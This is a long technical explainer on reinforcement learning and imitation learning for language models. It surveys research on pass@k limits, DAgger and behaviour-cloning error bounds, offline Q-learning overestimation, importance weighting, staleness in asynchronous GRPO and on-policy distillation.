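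Partial credit stopped helping after about 100 steps, when fewer than 0.01 percent of programs passed every test. In the second stage, the researchers returned to the all-or-nothing reward. Each step sampled 768 programs, so a success rate of 0.01 percent would produce one success about every 13 steps. The success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly, and the final model solved essentially all of the test puzzles.

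Sun and colleagues call the abrupt rise "grokking" and describe it as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy. The shape of the curve is limited evidence for this, because a behaviour that starts out rare can produce the same curve even if nothing new happens at the turning point, as in the earlier learning-time example. The comparison with ordinary GRPO is stronger evidence, because GRPO used the same starting model and the same final reward but never rose above zero.

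Easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if they were the right ones. After some basic puzzles, the researchers trained one model on recognising more general patterns in the tape and another on treating the tape as a binary number and comparing it with a threshold. The two sets of puzzles were about equally difficult, but the model trained on patterns went on to master the target puzzles, while the model trained on numbers stalled at a low success rate. On a harder family of puzzles, partial credit also failed. The share of tests passed rose a little, but no program passed them all.

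### Longer runs and harder problems

Most runs in the pass@k studies were fairly short, so the limits those studies found might disappear with more training. NVIDIA's long training run in *Scaling Up RL* improved its model's average score by 14.7 percent on mathematics, 13.9 percent on programming and 54.8 percent on logic puzzles. These scores are averages over sampled answers, so they don't show whether the starting model could have solved the same problems with more attempts. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the starting model repeatedly put its answers in the wrong kind of marker. On several harder categories of puzzle, the trained model often made no meaningful progress.

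Developers can also sample more answers to each prompt, which *BroRL* (2025) treats as a separate way to scale up training. A behaviour with a probability of 0.001 appears in 1.6 percent of groups of 16 answers and 40 percent of groups of 512. When Yue and colleagues raised the group size from 8 to 32, pass@128 improved, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

Ordinary benchmarks are poorly suited to measuring new abilities, because many base models can solve nearly every problem on them within 1,024 attempts. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built *MATH-Beyond* from 181 school-level competition problems, each of which at least one of their test models failed in all 1,024 attempts. They started with 53,682 problems, removed those with ambiguous answers or other defects, and kept hard ones that a stronger model could answer correctly.

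They define the expansion rate as the share of a base model's unsolved problems that its trained version solves in 1,024 attempts.

| Trained model | Method | Unsolved by base model | Solved after training | Expansion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 6 | 5% |
| NVIDIA's model, version 1, 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9 | 8% |
| NVIDIA's model, version 2, 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 11 | 10% |
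| Skywork-OR1, 7B | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21 | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 66 | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 77 | 66% |

Mayilvahanan and colleagues caution that this is not a like-for-like comparison, since the distilled models have different base models and training data. The lowest rates are also hard to interpret. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, it has a 36 percent chance of failing all 1,024 attempts and a 64 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in another 1,024. An unchanged base model might therefore score above zero if tested again. The 21 percent rate for Skywork-OR1 is more encouraging. Its developers used a higher sampling temperature and adjusted training to keep the answers varied, which may have helped it find new solutions.

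A few solutions from a teacher can help reinforcement learning extend the range of problems a model solves. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled a model 256 times on each training problem to find those it rarely or never solved. They picked 20 problems near the edge of its ability, trained it briefly on a teacher's solutions to them, and then ran GRPO on a suitable range of problems. They did this three times. Averaged over five models and three benchmarks, pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, while with ordinary reinforcement learning it was 0.5 points lower. The method changed both the choice of problems and the source of the solutions, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

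### Skills that a model has but does not combine

A model may fail at a task even though it can perform every step separately. In *Primitives and Paths*, Anqi Qu (2026) tested whether a model can learn to combine such steps through reinforcement learning. The steps were two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. The test problems required two to four operations, including at least one F and one G.

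Qu gave three small language models different supervised training, then ran the same 150 updates of GRPO on each version. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B:

| Supervised training | Pass@1 before GRPO | Pass@64 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% | 3.3% | 17.2% | 37.6% |
| F and G separately | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
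| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1% | 89.3% | 98.8% | 100% |

The model in the third row performed both operations perfectly when asked for one at a time, but GRPO did not improve its ability to combine them. The model in the second row almost always failed when asked to perform G alone, but it sometimes used G correctly inside a complete solution, and it improved with GRPO. In this experiment, occasional complete solutions predicted improvement better than success on the separate operations. Qu therefore concedes that the experiments do not show that measuring the separate skills improves the prediction.

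The Gemma-3-1B model was only an apparent exception. After learning F and G separately, it solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, but GRPO raised its pass@1 to 47.6 percent. According to the training logs, the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning. Those rare successes were apparently enough for GRPO to start improving the model.

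### Zero probability, rarity and missing combinations

Saying that a model "lacked" an ability can mean that the right behaviour had zero probability, that it was too rare to appear in the samples, or that the model had the necessary skills but did not combine them. Each case has different consequences for training.

Zero probability would set an absolute limit on any method that learns only from its own samples, as it does for the optimum under a KL penalty, but none of these experiments shows that a model's chance of success is exactly zero. If a model fails a problem 128 times, its true success rate could still be as high as 2.3 percent, by the usual 95 percent standard. Even 12,800 failures, the number implied by 128 attempts at each of 100 Manufactoria puzzles, are compatible with an average success rate of one in 4,300. Language models rarely give an answer a probability of exactly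 zero, but the sampling rule can. Yue and colleagues discarded the least likely tokens at each sampling step, so an answer that needed one of those tokens could never appear.

Rarity fits the evidence much better. Ordinary GRPO failed when its samples contained no successes, but it worked once partial credit, a few teacher solutions or some combined examples had made successes slightly more common. Where the starting model already succeeded fairly often, as on the 29 word problems, training mostly made it more reliable.

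Missing combinations are one reason a solution can be so rare. Suppose a task needs ten correct choices in a row, and the model makes each one correctly half the time. A complete solution appears about once in a thousand attempts. If practice on easier tasks raises each choice to 90 percent, complete solutions appear 35 percent of the time, even though the model may never have sampled one during that practice. Sun and colleagues saw this kind of combination when they trained a model to write simulations of bouncing balls. The model practised features such as rotating boxes, moving boxes and gravity separately, and afterwards solved 60 to 70 percent of problems that combined two of them, compared with almost none before. It still solved almost none of the problems that called for a different kind of solution, such as finding starting conditions that make a ball's path repeat exactly.

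So training, unlike random search over parameters, does not have every candidate policy within reach. The Manufactoria experiment shows this most directly. The ordinary GRPO run never found a policy that solved the puzzles, although the network could represent one and it would have earned the highest possible reward at any point in the run. The staged run reached such a policy through intermediate models that failed more than 99 percent of the time under the final reward. Without those models, the run would have had no successes to reinforce.

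## From fixed demonstrations to self-generated experience

Data from people or other models can contain successes that the learner never has, but they cover the situations those people and models got into, which may not be the ones the learner will face. Training methods can be ordered by who generated the data and how long ago:

| Method | Source of the data | Age of the data | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
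| Imitation | An expert | Older than the training run | The learner reaches states the expert never visited |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Any other policy, with rewards recorded | Older than the training run | Wrong beliefs about untried actions go uncorrected |
| Replay | Earlier versions of the learner | Up to many updates | Much of the data reflects behaviour the learner has abandoned |
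| Slightly old samples | A recent version of the learner | A few updates | A small mismatch, which reweighting can mostly correct |
| Fresh samples | The current policy | None | Sampling is expensive, and behaviour the policy never tries is missing |

### Why small errors compound

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict an expert's recorded actions. Training a language model to predict the next token of human text is a special case of behaviour cloning.

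Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with average probability ε in the states the expert visits. If errors had no lasting effects, the expected number of wrong actions in a task of T steps would be εT. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 0.1.

But an error can take the policy somewhere the expert never went. A car that has drifted towards the edge of the road gets a view that appears in none of the demonstrations, so training gives it no reason to steer back. In the worst case, it makes a mistake at every later step. The chance of leaving the expert's path at some point is at most the sum of the error rates over all T steps, which is εT. Leaving it costs at most T, so:

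expected extra cost ≤ εT × T = εT²

In the example, this bound is 10, a hundred times the cost without compounding. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some tasks reach the bound when all the errors fall on the first step. The policy fails at that step 10 percent of the time, which is an error rate of 0.001 averaged over 100 steps, and each failure ruins the whole run. If the errors are spread evenly over the steps, the expected cost is about 4.9.

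### Expert labels for the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation):

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action to take in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, train a new policy on all of it, and return to step 2.

After enough rounds, DAgger keeps the policy that does best in validation. The learner determines which states enter the data and the expert supplies the right answers, so DAgger falls between the rows of the table.

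Its guarantee, with C(π) for the expected total cost of a policy π and π* for the expert, is:

C(π) ≤ C(π*) + uTε_N + a constant

Here ε_N is the error rate of the best single policy on all the states collected in N rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

The proof treats each round as a new test of how well the current policy imitates the expert in the states that policy reaches. If the loss is strongly convex, retraining on all the data so far brings the average error over many rounds close to ε_N. At least one policy must do as well as the average, and its error is measured in states it reached itself, so the measurement already includes the states its mistakes lead to.

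If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T. If a single mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. A linear controller learned to steer from a human's demonstrations. Extra demonstrations did not help, because the laps were similar and contained no recoveries from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each about one lap long, the kart never fell off. In a version of Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the imitator often got stuck against one. DAgger collected labels for those positions, and the controller learned to get free.

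DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally, which can be dangerous. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of driving near a cliff. A learner that drives straight over the edge can easily match the expert from then on, because the expert's advice no longer varies. Their method, AggreVaTe, runs the learner up to a random moment, tries an action, hands control to the expert and records the total cost that follows. Actions that lead over the cliff therefore receive a high cost. The method can still fail if the expert is much more skilled than the learner. For example, it may favour a narrow cliff road that only the expert can drive, even though the learner could manage a longer, safer one.

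In the terms of performative prediction, a policy's error rate in the states it reaches itself is its performative risk, which has a single value for each policy. DAgger minimises a different loss that also covers states reached by earlier policies, so the same policy could have different training losses in two runs.

### When imitation does not compound errors

The εT² bound long served as the main theoretical argument for interactive methods such as DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain behaviour cloning can avoid the problem if it uses the log loss, −log π(a | s), which is also the standard loss for language models. Their main result requires four conditions:

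- The total reward of a run lies between 0 and R.
- The class of policies that training can produce includes the expert.
- The policy uses the same parameters at every step.
- The expert always takes the same action in the same state.

With n demonstrations and a class of |Π| policies, the learner's shortfall in expected reward is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than:

8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

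The bound does not depend on T, the number of steps in a run. With a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.014 for a run of either ten steps or ten thousand.

The argument is based on whole runs instead of single steps. Let ρ be the chance that learner and expert disagree at least once during a run. Both follow the same path until they first disagree, so ρ is the same whether the expert or the learner is in control. A run with no disagreement loses nothing, and any other run loses at most R, so the shortfall is at most Rρ. The log loss summed over the steps of a demonstration is the negative log-probability of all the expert's actions in it. Minimising the log loss therefore fits whole runs and makes ρ shrink in proportion to 1/n. The older bound is based on the error rate per step, so it must allow for ρ as large as εT.

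If every step can earn a reward of 1, then R = T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T, as it does with DAgger. Foster and colleagues proved that no method, interactive or not, can improve on this for every class of policies. Imitation is harder when the expert acts at random, and in the worst case the number of demonstrations needed grows with T², even with interaction.

In their experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, imitation did not get noticeably worse over longer runs once rewards were on the same scale. Performance did fall with length when a model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, which the researchers attribute to longer sequences needing a more complex policy.

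The requirement that the class include the expert is hard to meet. The racing and Mario experiments almost certainly violated it, since their linear controllers imitated a human in the racing game and a planner with access to the game's internal state in Mario. A small language model learning from a much larger one probably violates it too. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when the class does not include the expert, the error of log-loss training can again grow with length, even if some policy in the class approximates the expert well. The same is true of any objective that adds up a separate loss for each step, including the objectives of interactive methods. Other methods can avoid this growth in principle, but the known ones need impractical amounts of computation.

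Robots face another difficulty, because their actions are continuous and an imitator never matches the expert exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a smooth, deterministic imitator's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. Committing to several actions at a time helped in their simulations, and demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of states can also prevent the problem. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends testing imitators on complete tasks, because a low error on held-out demonstrations does not guarantee success.

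### Values of actions nobody tried

Offline reinforcement learning also starts from a fixed dataset, but the dataset includes rewards, so the learner can try to do better than whoever generated the data. This requires estimating the results of actions that the data may not contain. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes this as answering "what if" questions.

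A common approach is Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward after action a in state s. For each recorded step, with reward r and next state s′, it moves the estimate towards:

r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

The maximum covers every possible action in the next state, including those missing from the data. Suppose there are ten actions, all worth 0.5, and the data contain only one of them. The network estimates that action's value correctly, but its estimates for the other nine have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.65 on average. The policy will prefer that action because of the error, and the previous state's estimate will also be too high. Repeated updates can carry such errors back through the whole task and add to them.

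With a fixed dataset, nothing corrects the estimate. If the policy could act, it would try the overrated action, receive a reward of 0.5 and lower its estimate. Replay methods train on random samples of stored experience from many earlier versions of the learner, but they still allow this correction because the latest policy keeps adding new experience.

The standard remedy is pessimism about unfamiliar actions. One version lowers each action's estimated value by a penalty that grows with the network's uncertainty. With a penalty of 0.2 in the example, the highest of the nine guesses falls to about 0.45 on average, so the policy usually keeps the familiar action. Another version keeps the policy close to the one that generated the data, much as a KL penalty keeps a language model close to its reference policy. Either version can miss real improvements. If one of the nine actions were worth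 0.6, the same penalty would usually prevent the policy from choosing it. Levine and colleagues also note that staying close to a poor behaviour policy can rule out much better ones.

Offline learning can work without such remedies when the data are plentiful and varied. Levine and colleagues describe a robot that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 recorded attempts, although it then improved considerably with practice of its own.

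### Two networks, one stream of data

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether it matters who generates the data when everything else is equal. They based the test on a 1963 psychology experiment in which two young animals received the same visual input, but only one controlled the movements that produced it. Only the animal that controlled the movements developed normal vision.

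In the "tandem" version, two networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights learned to play Atari games by Q-learning. The active network chose the moves, and both networks trained on identical batches of the resulting experience, in the same order, over 200 million steps of play. The passive network played only in tests, which did not add to the training data.

The active network learned to play, but the passive one generally did not. After 100 million steps, their top-rated actions differed in more than 75 percent of states on average across 57 games. In about 12 of the games, the passive network greatly overestimated the value of some actions, and the overestimates grew during training.

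The data correct the mistakes of the network that generated them. Suppose the active network overrates jumping and the passive network overrates ducking. When the active network jumps and loses a life, both networks learn that jumping was a mistake. But the data don't include what happens after ducking, so the passive network continues to overrate it.

A second experiment removed the difference in starting weights. The researchers trained one network, copied it, and froze the original, which kept playing to generate training data for the copy. The copy began as a skilled player, and its data came from a policy identical to its own starting policy, yet its performance collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games.

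Ostrovski and colleagues considered three possible causes:

- **Learning from its own estimates.** When the passive network received the active network's targets instead of computing its own, the overestimates disappeared, but most of the gap in performance remained. The copied network also collapsed when it simply learned to predict the total rewards that had followed each recorded action. They conclude that this feature of Q-learning amplifies the problem but does not cause it.
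- **Gaps in the data.** When the active network took more random actions, the passive network did better relative to it. A larger store of past experience mostly delayed the failure.
- **Overgeneralisation by the network.** When the passive network shared all the active network's layers except the last, it played equally well. In smaller control tasks, wider networks had a smaller gap and deeper ones a larger gap.

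They attribute the failure mainly to the last two in combination, with the network extrapolating wrongly to actions that are rare in the data. More training on the same data made the passive network worse, so the failure was not simply due to too little training.

Training a policy on its own play reinforces its habits but also exposes its mistakes. When 10 to 20 percent of the passive network's training data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50 percent it disappeared.

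These results concern networks that estimate the value of every action and take the one with the highest estimate. GRPO does not estimate the value of answers it has not sampled, so this kind of failure does not directly apply to it. The experiment shows that, at least for Q-learning, a dataset good enough to train one network can fail to train another with the same design.

### Reweighting old data

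A policy gradient is an average over the current policy's trajectories, so data from another policy give the wrong average. Importance weighting corrects this by counting each trajectory in proportion to how much more likely the current policy is to produce it. With π for the current policy and β for the behaviour policy, a trajectory's weight is:

w = π(a₁ | s₁)/β(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂)/β(a₂ | s₂) × …

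The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel.

Reweighting old answers works well for a single action. Suppose the old policy gave the correct answer, 408, a quarter of the time and the current one gives it half the time. Each old correct answer gets a weight of 2, and each wrong one gets ⅔. If 25 of 100 old answers are correct, the estimated success rate is 25 × 2 / 100, or 50 percent, which matches the current policy's rate. But reweighting can't account for an answer the old policy never gave.

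The ratios multiply over a long sequence. If each action in a trajectory is 1.1 times as likely under the current policy, the trajectory's weight after 100 steps is about 13,800. If each is 0.9 times as likely, the weight is about 0.00003. A few trajectories can then dominate the estimate, while most contribute almost nothing.

The further apart the policies are, the faster this becomes a problem. The average squared importance weight is roughly how many times as many trajectories the program needs to keep the same accuracy.

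| Current probability of the first action | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2.7 | 21,000 |
| 0.70 | 2.8 million | About 3 × 10⁶⁴ |

Levine and colleagues therefore consider importance weighting most suitable when the policy differs only slightly from the one that generated the data. With a fixed dataset, this rarely stays true for long, because training is meant to change the policy. Rescaling the weights so that they average 1 makes the estimate less noisy but slightly biased. A program can also leave out the ratios for actions that came after a reward, because those actions could not have affected that reward.

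PPO and GRPO apply a clipped ratio to each token separately, which avoids multiplying ratios across the whole sequence. However, these ratios do not correct for the change in the probability of generating the preceding text. The resulting bias is small when the policy has been updated only a few times since the samples were generated.

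## Fresh, delayed and fixed data in training language models

Generating answers takes up much of the time in reinforcement learning for language models, so developers want to use each batch for as long as possible. They can use a batch only until its answers, which came from an older version of the model, stop being useful for training the current one.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by varying the age of the data. A copy of the model generates the answers and syncs with the model in training after every s updates. With s = 1, the data are always fresh. In the offline runs, the starting model generates all the answers before training begins. Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and all but the GRPO run used DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

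For mathematics, a checker marked the answers, and the program paired a random correct answer with a random wrong one to the same problem. The table shows percent accuracy on three test sets.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| DPO, fixed data | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, new data every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO, new data every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
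| DPO, new data every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO, new data every update | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Fixed data gave roughly half of the available gain, and refreshing the data every 100 updates gave the rest. Refreshing more often added no measurable gain.

For instruction following, a reward model scored answers to real users' requests, and the program paired the best with the worst. GPT-4 models then judged the results on two benchmarks.

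| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO, fixed data | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new data every 10 updates | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new data every 5 updates | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, new data every update | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, new data every update | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On AlpacaEval, the largest difference is again between fixed data and data refreshed occasionally. The pattern is less clear on Arena-Hard, where refreshing every 10 updates gave only about 40 percent of the improvement from fully fresh data. Refreshing every 100 updates made these runs too unstable to use.

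Fixed data become less useful as the policy changes. Suppose the starting model often answers 398 for 17 × 24, and training teaches it to avoid that mistake. If the model now sometimes answers 480, the fixed comparisons may contain no example of the new mistake. Zhao and colleagues argue that in preference training generally, fresh comparisons expose ranking errors that fixed ones miss.

The age of the data may not explain the whole difference. In some settings, Lanchantin and colleagues also reset the reference policy whenever they updated the generating copy, which let the trained model move further from the starting model.

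### Training while other machines generate

In synchronous training, the learner waits until every answer in a batch is finished. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that generation takes 50 to 80 percent of each training step, and that the longest 1 percent of answers can be more than ten times the median length. Many machines are therefore idle while a few finish the longest answers.

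In asynchronous training, some machines generate answers continuously while others update the model with whatever answers are ready, so the data arrive with some delay, called staleness. Part of the delay builds up while the model writes the answer, and part while the finished answer waits in a queue. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) found that a training step on six GPUs took 97 seconds with synchronous training and 26 seconds with asynchronous training.

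Lanchantin and colleagues used GRPO only with fresh data. To see how it copes with delay, Song and colleagues trained two small Llama models on mathematics and updated the generating copy every S updates. The delay grew from 0 to S − 1 and then returned to 0. They used no correction for delay beyond GRPO's usual clipped ratios. This table shows how many updates each run completed before its reward collapsed, for different learning rates, or step sizes, η:

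| S | η = 10⁻⁶ | η = 5 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Runs were stable when the product of the interval S and the learning rate η was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. The largest safe learning rate is therefore roughly proportional to 1/S, so a developer who quadruples the interval needs about a quarter of the learning rate.

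Among the runs that collapsed, the timing depended only on the learning rate η, and the number of updates before collapse multiplied by η was always 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, tested with S = 16, showed the same pattern, but the product was twice as large. The agreement looks more exact than it is, because Song and colleagues recorded collapses only when they updated the generating copy. With S = 32, a collapse recorded at update 32 could have happened at any point in the first 32 updates.

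Their explanation starts from the optimiser, which rescales gradients so that the size of a step depends mainly on η. Between synchronisations, the learner therefore moves at most a distance proportional to Sη from the policy that generated its data. They proved that, under smoothness conditions, the resulting error in the update is at most proportional to this distance. If the error reinforces the learner's recent movement strongly enough, successive updates keep pointing the same way. The policy then drifts at a steady speed and leaves the region where the GRPO objective is reliable. After t updates it has drifted a distance proportional to ηt, which would explain why collapse comes at a fixed value of ηt. This account of the drift is a model of the process and depends on the drift persisting from one synchronisation to the next.

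Reducing the learning rate can therefore delay a collapse without preventing it, and a long rise in reward does not prove that a run is stable. To test whether their stable runs were only slow to fail, Song and colleagues trained the larger Llama model with S = 32 and learning rates between 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 8 × 10⁻⁸. All four went about 1,400 updates without collapsing, more than twice as long as the fixed total would have allowed.

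In policy training, late feedback leads to overshooting because each update starts from wherever the previous ones have taken the policy. Delay could not destabilise a random search in this way, because a candidate's score would be the same whenever it arrived.

### How much delay costs

Hu and colleagues found that small delays did almost no harm. Their system, built at the Chinese company Meituan, keeps several versions of the policy running, lets each version finish the answers it started, and limits the delay to three versions. In a 100-step test with a 32-billion-parameter model, the reward stayed close to that of synchronous training, while the system processed up to 2.12 times as many tokens per second. They also used the system to train a 560-billion-parameter model on thousands of processors, but for that model they compared only the speed with that of synchronous training.

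Reward in the 100-step test depended on more than the length of the delay. A second system had the same limit on delay but let a new version of the model continue answers that an older one had begun, and it ended with a lower reward. A third system, which trained on data one step old, also ended lower.

Li and colleagues found a larger drop in performance when they allowed delays of up to about eight updates. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, an eight-billion-parameter model averaged 36.3 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.1 percent for synchronous training. They then discarded surplus answers from the queue, starting with the most outdated. Their measure of age counts waiting time in full, but gives less weight to time spent generating if newer versions of the model assign similar probabilities to the text. Discarding these answers raised the average to 41.3 percent, and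 a training step still took only 28 seconds.

Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, found that ordinary GRPO lost between 3.5 and 7.4 percentage points of average accuracy across four models at a delay of 16 updates. They noticed that successive gradients were almost perpendicular in synchronous training but pointed in increasingly similar directions before a delayed run collapsed. Their correction, GAC, shrinks the part of each gradient that lies along the previous one and skips the update if the overlap is too large. With GAC, all four models came within half a point of their average accuracy in synchronous training.

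This correction did not help at much longer delays. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026) simulated a system in which longer answers arrived later, with average delays of about 140 to 160 updates. An eight-billion-parameter model averaged 36.1 percent with GRPO, 35.6 percent with GAC and 59.6 percent with the paper's own method.

One method gives each complete answer an importance weight and limits the average weight within each group. Suppose four answers have weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.1 and 5.6, which average 2, and the limit is 1.2. The method multiplies all four weights by 0.6, so the answers keep their relative influence. Applying the limit to each answer separately would discard the fourth answer. With a fixed delay of 128 updates, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 59.0 percent on Math500 with the group limit, 55.4 percent with separate limits and 35.3 percent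 with ordinary GRPO.

A theoretical bound from He and colleagues on how well training converges also helps to reconcile the different findings. It contains a term proportional to η⁴ times the average fourth power of the delay, where η is the learning rate. If every answer has the same delay τ, this is (ητ)⁴, so halving the learning rate offsets a doubling of the delay. Song and colleagues found much the same trade-off by experiment. A delay of three updates can therefore be harmless at a learning rate where a delay of 16 is not, and a correction that works at a delay of 16 may fail at 150.

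The exact limits differ between systems. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and S = 8, Song and colleagues' Llama models collapsed after 32 updates. With the same learning rate and delays of up to eight updates, Li and colleagues' Qwen model learned more slowly at first but did not collapse in this way. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, longer delays brought earlier collapse, at about 220, 150 and 130 updates for delays of 8, 16 and 32, whereas S did not affect the timing in Song and colleagues' sweep. Song and colleagues' model of the drift allows the timing to vary with delay if the drift has not yet reached its full speed.

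### Training on the model's own successes

A simpler way to use a model's own samples is to keep the correct answers and run supervised training on them. A model that learned to reproduce those answers exactly would no longer make mistakes on the problems it had solved. It would use its successful methods in the same proportions as before, as in the optimum under a KL penalty when β approaches zero.

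Training on successes is the policy gradient without a baseline if the samples are fresh and the program takes only one small step on each batch. The average update is then the gradient of the success rate. Whether training on successes amounts to imitation or reinforcement learning therefore depends on how long the program reuses the same samples.

The filter also affects how much each problem counts. If the program keeps every correct answer, a problem the model solves 90 percent of the time supplies nine times as many examples as one it solves 10 percent of the time. Keeping the same number of successes for each solved problem removes this imbalance.

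In the experiment on shorter reasoning in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, fresh filtered samples worked better than datasets rebuilt every 50 steps. But Lanchantin and colleagues saw no drop in mathematics performance with an interval of 100 steps. The two experiments used different loss functions and one also rewarded brevity, so the acceptable age of the data may depend on the method and the goal.

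### A teacher that grades the student's own text

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model supplies its own probabilities for the next token at each position. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. As in DAgger, the student is trained on how to continue after its own mistakes. The feedback is also much more detailed than a single score for the whole answer.

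*AsyncOPD* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two directions of the KL divergence between student and teacher. The forward KL is D_KL(q ‖ p) and the reverse KL is D_KL(p ‖ q), where p is the student's next-token probabilities and q is the teacher's.

Reducing the reverse KL is equivalent to a policy gradient in which each token's advantage is log q − log p, where q is the teacher's probability of choosing the token and p is the student's. For example, if the student chooses a token half the time and the teacher chooses it 10 percent of the time, its advantage is −1.61.

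The direction of the KL divergence matters a great deal for rare tokens. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the student gives the first a probability of 0.001 while the teacher gives it 0.5. If each token has its own logit, the forward KL raises the first token's logit at a rate of 0.499 and the reverse KL at only 0.007. The reverse KL is slower because its gradient is multiplied by p, the student's probability for the token, which also slows ordinary reinforcement learning. With the forward KL, a teacher can quickly introduce a token the student would almost never choose, but only in situations the student reaches.

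Delay also affects the two directions of KL divergence differently. Kang and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter student with a 30-billion-parameter teacher. The reverse KL gave higher accuracy with fresh data, but its accuracy fell faster as the data aged, and the forward KL eventually overtook it. Storing the teacher's probabilities for every possible token takes a lot of storage, so programs keep only some of them. By the time of the update, the student may give high probability to tokens whose teacher probabilities were not stored. This matters more for the reverse KL because it weights tokens by the student's probabilities.

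The best remedy tested was to recalculate the advantage with the current student's probabilities and reweight the old samples without clipping. Two methods designed for delayed reinforcement learning did no better. Scoring several possible next tokens at each position also helped, and scoring four worked about as well as scoring 64. With these changes, asynchronous training was 1.6 to 3.8 times as fast as synchronous training and reached similar accuracy.

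### Why fresh samples help when the labels are old

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines a puzzle about two ways of learning from human preferences. One fits the policy directly to a fixed set of comparisons, as DPO does. The other fits a reward model to the same comparisons and uses it to score fresh answers from the policy. The second usually works better, even though the fresh answers contain no new human judgements and the reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the data it learned from.

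The two approaches give the same result under idealised conditions. Suppose the reward model can represent exactly the functions of the form log π(y | x), where π is a policy that the network can represent. Fitting the reward model to the comparisons is then the same problem as fitting a policy. If π̂ is the best-fitting policy, the reward is r(y) = log π̂(y | x). The next stage finds the policy with the highest expected reward plus entropy, a measure of the policy's randomness. That policy is proportional to exp(r(y)), so it is π̂ again. Swamy and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for DPO with a reference policy.

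In practice, the two approaches still gave different results. The researchers trained Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same optimiser, starting model and human data for both. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new training pair. After the same number of updates, this policy beat the one trained only on the original pairs, as judged by GPT-4o. Online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without further human data.

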